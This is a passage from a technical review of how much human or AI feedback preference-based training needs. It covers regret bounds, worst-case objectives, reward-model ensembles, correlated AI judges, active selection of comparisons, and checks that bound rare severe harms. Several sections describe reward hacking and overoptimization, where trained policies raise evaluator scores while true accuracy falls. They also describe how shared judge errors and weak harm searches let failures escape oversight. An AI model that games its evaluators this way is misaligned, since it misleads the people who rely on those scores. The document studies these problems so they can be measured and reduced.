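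In Appel and Kosoy's analysis, the estimation error for a finite list of models grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. At 95% confidence, going from 1,000 models to a million raises the main term of the regret by about 28%, assuming the longer list doesn't make it harder to find out which models are wrong. The analysis measures that difficulty separately.

Appel and Kosoy also improved the regret bound for tasks with several steps, where an adversary can choose among transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know in advance. Over T episodes, an earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), and theirs grows as √T. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states, S. If total reward per episode is at most 1, it is smaller than the earlier one only after about S⁷A episodes, where A is the number of actions. With ten states and five actions, that is about 50 million episodes.

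Their algorithms may take too much computation to run. Kosoy and Pathak found a class of linear problems for which a fast algorithm also achieves √T regret. They first describe a simpler algorithm that repeats each action n times and averages the outcomes, which leaves an error of about 1/√n. Its regret is of order n + T/√n, which is T^(2/3) at the best choice of n. This slower rate comes from the algorithm rather than the problems. They also prove that several small extensions of their class are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

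## How much feedback a cautious training run needs

Suppose a developer has trained a model for average performance on 100,000 comparisons and now wants to halve the error. At the ordinary rate of n^(-1/2), this takes 400,000 comparisons in total. The table adds two worst-case objectives from the section on reweighted data. One is CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The other is the worst case over a Cressie–Read set with k = 1.25 and ρ = 1, which guards against shifts towards rare prompts and has a proved rate of n^(-1/5).

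| Target | Comparisons needed to halve its own error | Comparisons needed for half the plain run's error |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Worst 5% of cases | 400,000 | 8 million |
| Rare shifts | 3.2 million | at least 7 billion |

Only 5,000 of the 100,000 comparisons fall in the worst 5%, so the error in the CVaR estimate starts about 4.5 times as large and then shrinks at the ordinary rate. The rare-shift objective starts with a larger error that shrinks more slowly. Its last entry comes from the earlier example of harmful responses, where 100,000 judgments determined the average to within 0.43 percentage points but left an unavoidable error of 2.25 points in the worst case. At two minutes each, 400,000 judgments take about 13,000 hours, and 8 million take about 270,000.

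These figures show how data requirements scale, but they don't forecast what a particular run will need, because the constants in the bounds are loose. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, simulated 120 settings in which a system picks the best of several responses using noisy judges, and compared the resulting loss in quality with their bound on it. The measured loss never exceeded 11.6% of the bound. If error falls as n^(-1/2), a bound 8.6 times too high (1/0.116) overstates the data requirement 74-fold.

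Sometimes the exponent is wrong too. Under the n^(-1/4) bound for robust DPO from the opening section, a run with 100,000 comparisons would need 1.6 million to halve its parameter error. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells analyse the same two algorithms, versions of DPO with Wasserstein and KL ambiguity sets, and obtain a rate of n^(-1/2). This lowers the requirement to 400,000. The algorithms didn't change, so the extra 1.2 million comparisons came from looseness in the earlier proofs. The new result assumes linear rewards and data that cover every direction of the parameters.

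### The feedback behind recent experiments

Recent published experiments use about as many comparisons as the plain run, or far fewer. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons, with prompts from a repository that Google DeepMind routinely uses for post-training. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 examples for each of three tasks. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

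All three used AI models in place of human judges. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It drew each choice from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the simulated raters never got tired and never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Savings measured this way may not carry over fully to people.

### Errors that an ensemble can't see

To get a pessimistic estimate from neural networks, developers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They can then use the lowest score, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score in DPO, treating each of several trained policies as a separate reward estimate.

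Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are versions of one formula,

effective reward = −b · log( average of exp(−r/b) ),

where the average is over the reward models' scores r, and b controls the degree of caution. A very large b gives the plain average and a b near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b.

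Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1, for an average of 1.4. At b = 1, the formula gives 0.43 and the variance penalty gives 0.60. At b = 0.1, the formula gives −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −6.6, far below any model's score. The variance penalty is also less reliable with small ensembles, because a variance estimated from five scores has a typical error of about 71%.

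Disagreement also misses any error that all the models share. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation c, the variance of their average error is

σ² · ( 1/J + c(J−1)/J ).

Averaging J judges with pairwise correlation c gives the same variance as averaging J/(1 + (J−1)c) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

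More data corrects some of the errors that reward models share, but not all of them. Suppose five reward models learn from the same 100 comparisons between answers A and B, and 60 favour A even though the population is evenly split. All five models agree because they overrate A by about the same amount, and a larger sample would correct them. But if people choose longer answers regardless of quality, more comparisons from the same people make the models more certain of the wrong reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a convergence rate for averaging reward models from different training runs. Averaging removes the differences between runs but leaves any error they share.

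Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives confident answers an extra half point, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were half a point better. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its own noise looks like an error that all the other judges share. Two outside measures with independent errors can solve this, but only with a lot of data. With 80 test prompts, the estimated variance of the judges' error was about 0.017, and the margin for uncertainty was 0.61. Shrinking that margin to a useful size would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

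Searching harder for high scores makes any remaining error more harmful. When a system picks the best of K responses, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected loss of quality by 2√(2v·log K), where v measures the variance of the judges' average error. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this bound by 73%. To return the bound to its original level, v must fall to a third of its value. If v is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, that takes 300,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. If the error is a bias the judges share, extra comparisons don't help.

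### Does caution pay at a fixed data size?

Hahami and colleagues trace the use of ensembles to earlier work by Leo Gao and colleagues, who documented overoptimization, and by Coste and colleagues, who found that pessimistic ensembles reduce it. Results from newer tests are mixed.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report one of the larger gains in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. A response is probably unusual if the network predicts its features poorly, so they subtract the prediction error from its reward. Training the network requires prompts and generated responses but no human judgments. They trained it only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then sampled up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often the selected answer was correct. The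 table gives the percentages for 512 samples.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring the reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks. But on two of them, picking the most ordinary response without a reward model did better than using the reward model with the penalty, and on the third it did nearly as well. Much of the benefit therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model, and the penalty might help less with a better one.

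Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model. They repeatedly use it to select the best of several responses, then train it to lower the reward of those selections relative to a reference policy while staying accurate on the recorded comparisons. The accuracy term is a sum over all comparisons, so a larger dataset limits the pessimism more. On a summarization task, best-of-N sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. Both versions used the same comparisons and no KL penalty.

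Taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement brought no measurable benefit in Afrin and Shihab's test. Five judges chose among a 360-million-parameter model's 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The minimum and the disagreement penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 problems, compared with 12 for the plain average. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The test had little power to distinguish the rules because only 3% of the model's answers were correct.

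Training against an ensemble can still end in collapse if it continues for long enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), reward rose more smoothly when a model learned from several evaluators than when it learned from one. In both cases, however, accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising.

Wolf and colleagues tested whether it is better to use a fixed supply of comparisons to train one reward model or several. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter model to simulate the human judge. Each round collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses. With small reward models of 70 million parameters, training one model on all the comparisons pooled together worked best. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter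 reward models, averaging their scores and taking the minimum both improved and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every design.

### Asking for more useful comparisons

Fresh comparisons helped in that experiment because they covered the responses the current policy was producing. After one round, a policy that had moved far from its starting point scored below zero on true quality. After four rounds, policies that had moved as far still scored above zero if each round restarted training from the original policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, average true quality did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with fresh comparisons.

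Asghari and colleagues also choose which responses to compare. For each prompt, their system generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predict which response in each pair would win, and the system gets feedback on the pair for which their predictions vary most. In a sentiment classification task, for example, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would provide almost no information, while comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would show which label is preferred.

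With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched what ordinary offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. If the same saving applied to the plain run, it could use 10,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. The tenfold saving comes from several changes, including updating the policy after every batch of 64 prompts and a small adjustment that prevents late collapse, so selection accounts for only part of it. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this requires extending the curve for offline RLHF to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they tested.

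Oh and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared active selection with random selection from the current policy's responses, using online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection didn't consistently raise the win rate, and each cycle of selecting and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and one of the judges, random selection lowered general benchmark scores by 9.6 points on average, though results varied greatly between runs, while active selection left the scores almost unchanged.

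Differences between the two experiments may explain the results. Oh and colleagues' rule picks pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward, whereas Asghari and colleagues' rule picks pairs on which its networks disagree. Comparisons with a large reward gap carry little information, as the section on human comparisons showed. In addition, random selection in Oh and colleagues' test already used fresh responses from the current policy, so it had much of the advantage that offline RLHF lacks.

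A developer can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe some methods that select annotators by expertise and others that choose the annotator and the comparison together. If the developer knows which groups matter, they can sample those groups directly instead of searching for a small minority among random users.

Changing the ambiguity set can reduce the feedback needed by more than any of these methods. Halving the error takes 3.2 million comparisons at k = 1.25 but 400,000 with the chi-squared set, k = 2, which gives weaker protection against very rare prompts. Unlabelled responses, which are easy to collect, can also help, as Yu and colleagues' penalty shows. But they can't replace every judgment, as the persistent error of Liu and colleagues' LatentCP-DPO showed.

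For long tasks, the number of judgments needed depends heavily on what people judge. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies a pessimistic learner that receives one score for a whole task of H steps. When the score is the total reward plus noise, the learner needs about H⁴C*/ε² recorded attempts. Doubling the task length therefore multiplies the requirement by 16 for the same ε, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid this growth. If people instead compare two complete attempts, the number of comparisons needed grows with H at the same rate.

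If an attempt counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the amount of data needed can grow as 2^H. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, only one of which works, and the recorded attempts choose at random. At each step, half the attempts choose the right option, so C* is only 2. But only about one in a million attempts succeeds at every step, and all the failures receive the same feedback. Judging each step separately would reveal the right options after a handful of attempts.

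### Rare severe harms

Even with better comparisons, a developer has to check the final model's responses to establish that a severe harm is rare. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random checks is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n checks find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checks with no failures, or 10,000 hours of work at two minutes per check.

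A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 checks. If the checkers notice only half of all harms, they must check 600,000 responses without finding a failure. If they all overlook the same kind of harm, no number of checks will reveal it. This is a serious concern when the checkers are AI judges with correlated errors.

The bound also applies only to the model tested. A new version needs new checks unless something limits how much its behaviour can change. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of weight β = 1, the optimal policy gives no response more than 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does. If the reference policy has passed 300,000 checks, the new policy's failure rate is then at most 2.7 in 100,000. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the same checks only limit the failure rate to about 22%.

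Further assumptions can replace most of the checks.

| Assumption | Clean checks needed | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from real use | 300,000 | Harms that arise only in new conditions go unnoticed |
| All severe harms come from a known 1% of prompts | 3,000, all from that 1% | The checks miss harms on other prompts |
| A targeted search makes harms at least 100 times as common as in real use | 3,000 | The true rate can be far above the bound |
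| A filter's misses are unrelated to which harms the model produces | 3,000 on the model and 300 on the filter | Harms that get past the model also get past the filter |

A search for harmful responses is useful even if it doesn't support a bound, because the developer can fix any failure it finds. A search that finds nothing rules out a rate of 1 in 100,000 only if harms really are 100 times as common among its prompts, and finding nothing doesn't establish that they are. A developer could test the search by planting known failures in a model and counting how many it finds, but real failures may be harder to find than planted ones.

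In the last row, 3,000 clean checks bound the model's failure rate at 1 in 1,000, and a filter that catches all of 300 harmful examples misses at most 1 in 100. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 1 in 100,000 on failures that get past the filter, with at least 90% confidence because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. The multiplication is valid only if the filter catches the harms this model produces as reliably as it catches the test examples. A filter trained on the same judgments as the model may well miss the harms the model produces.
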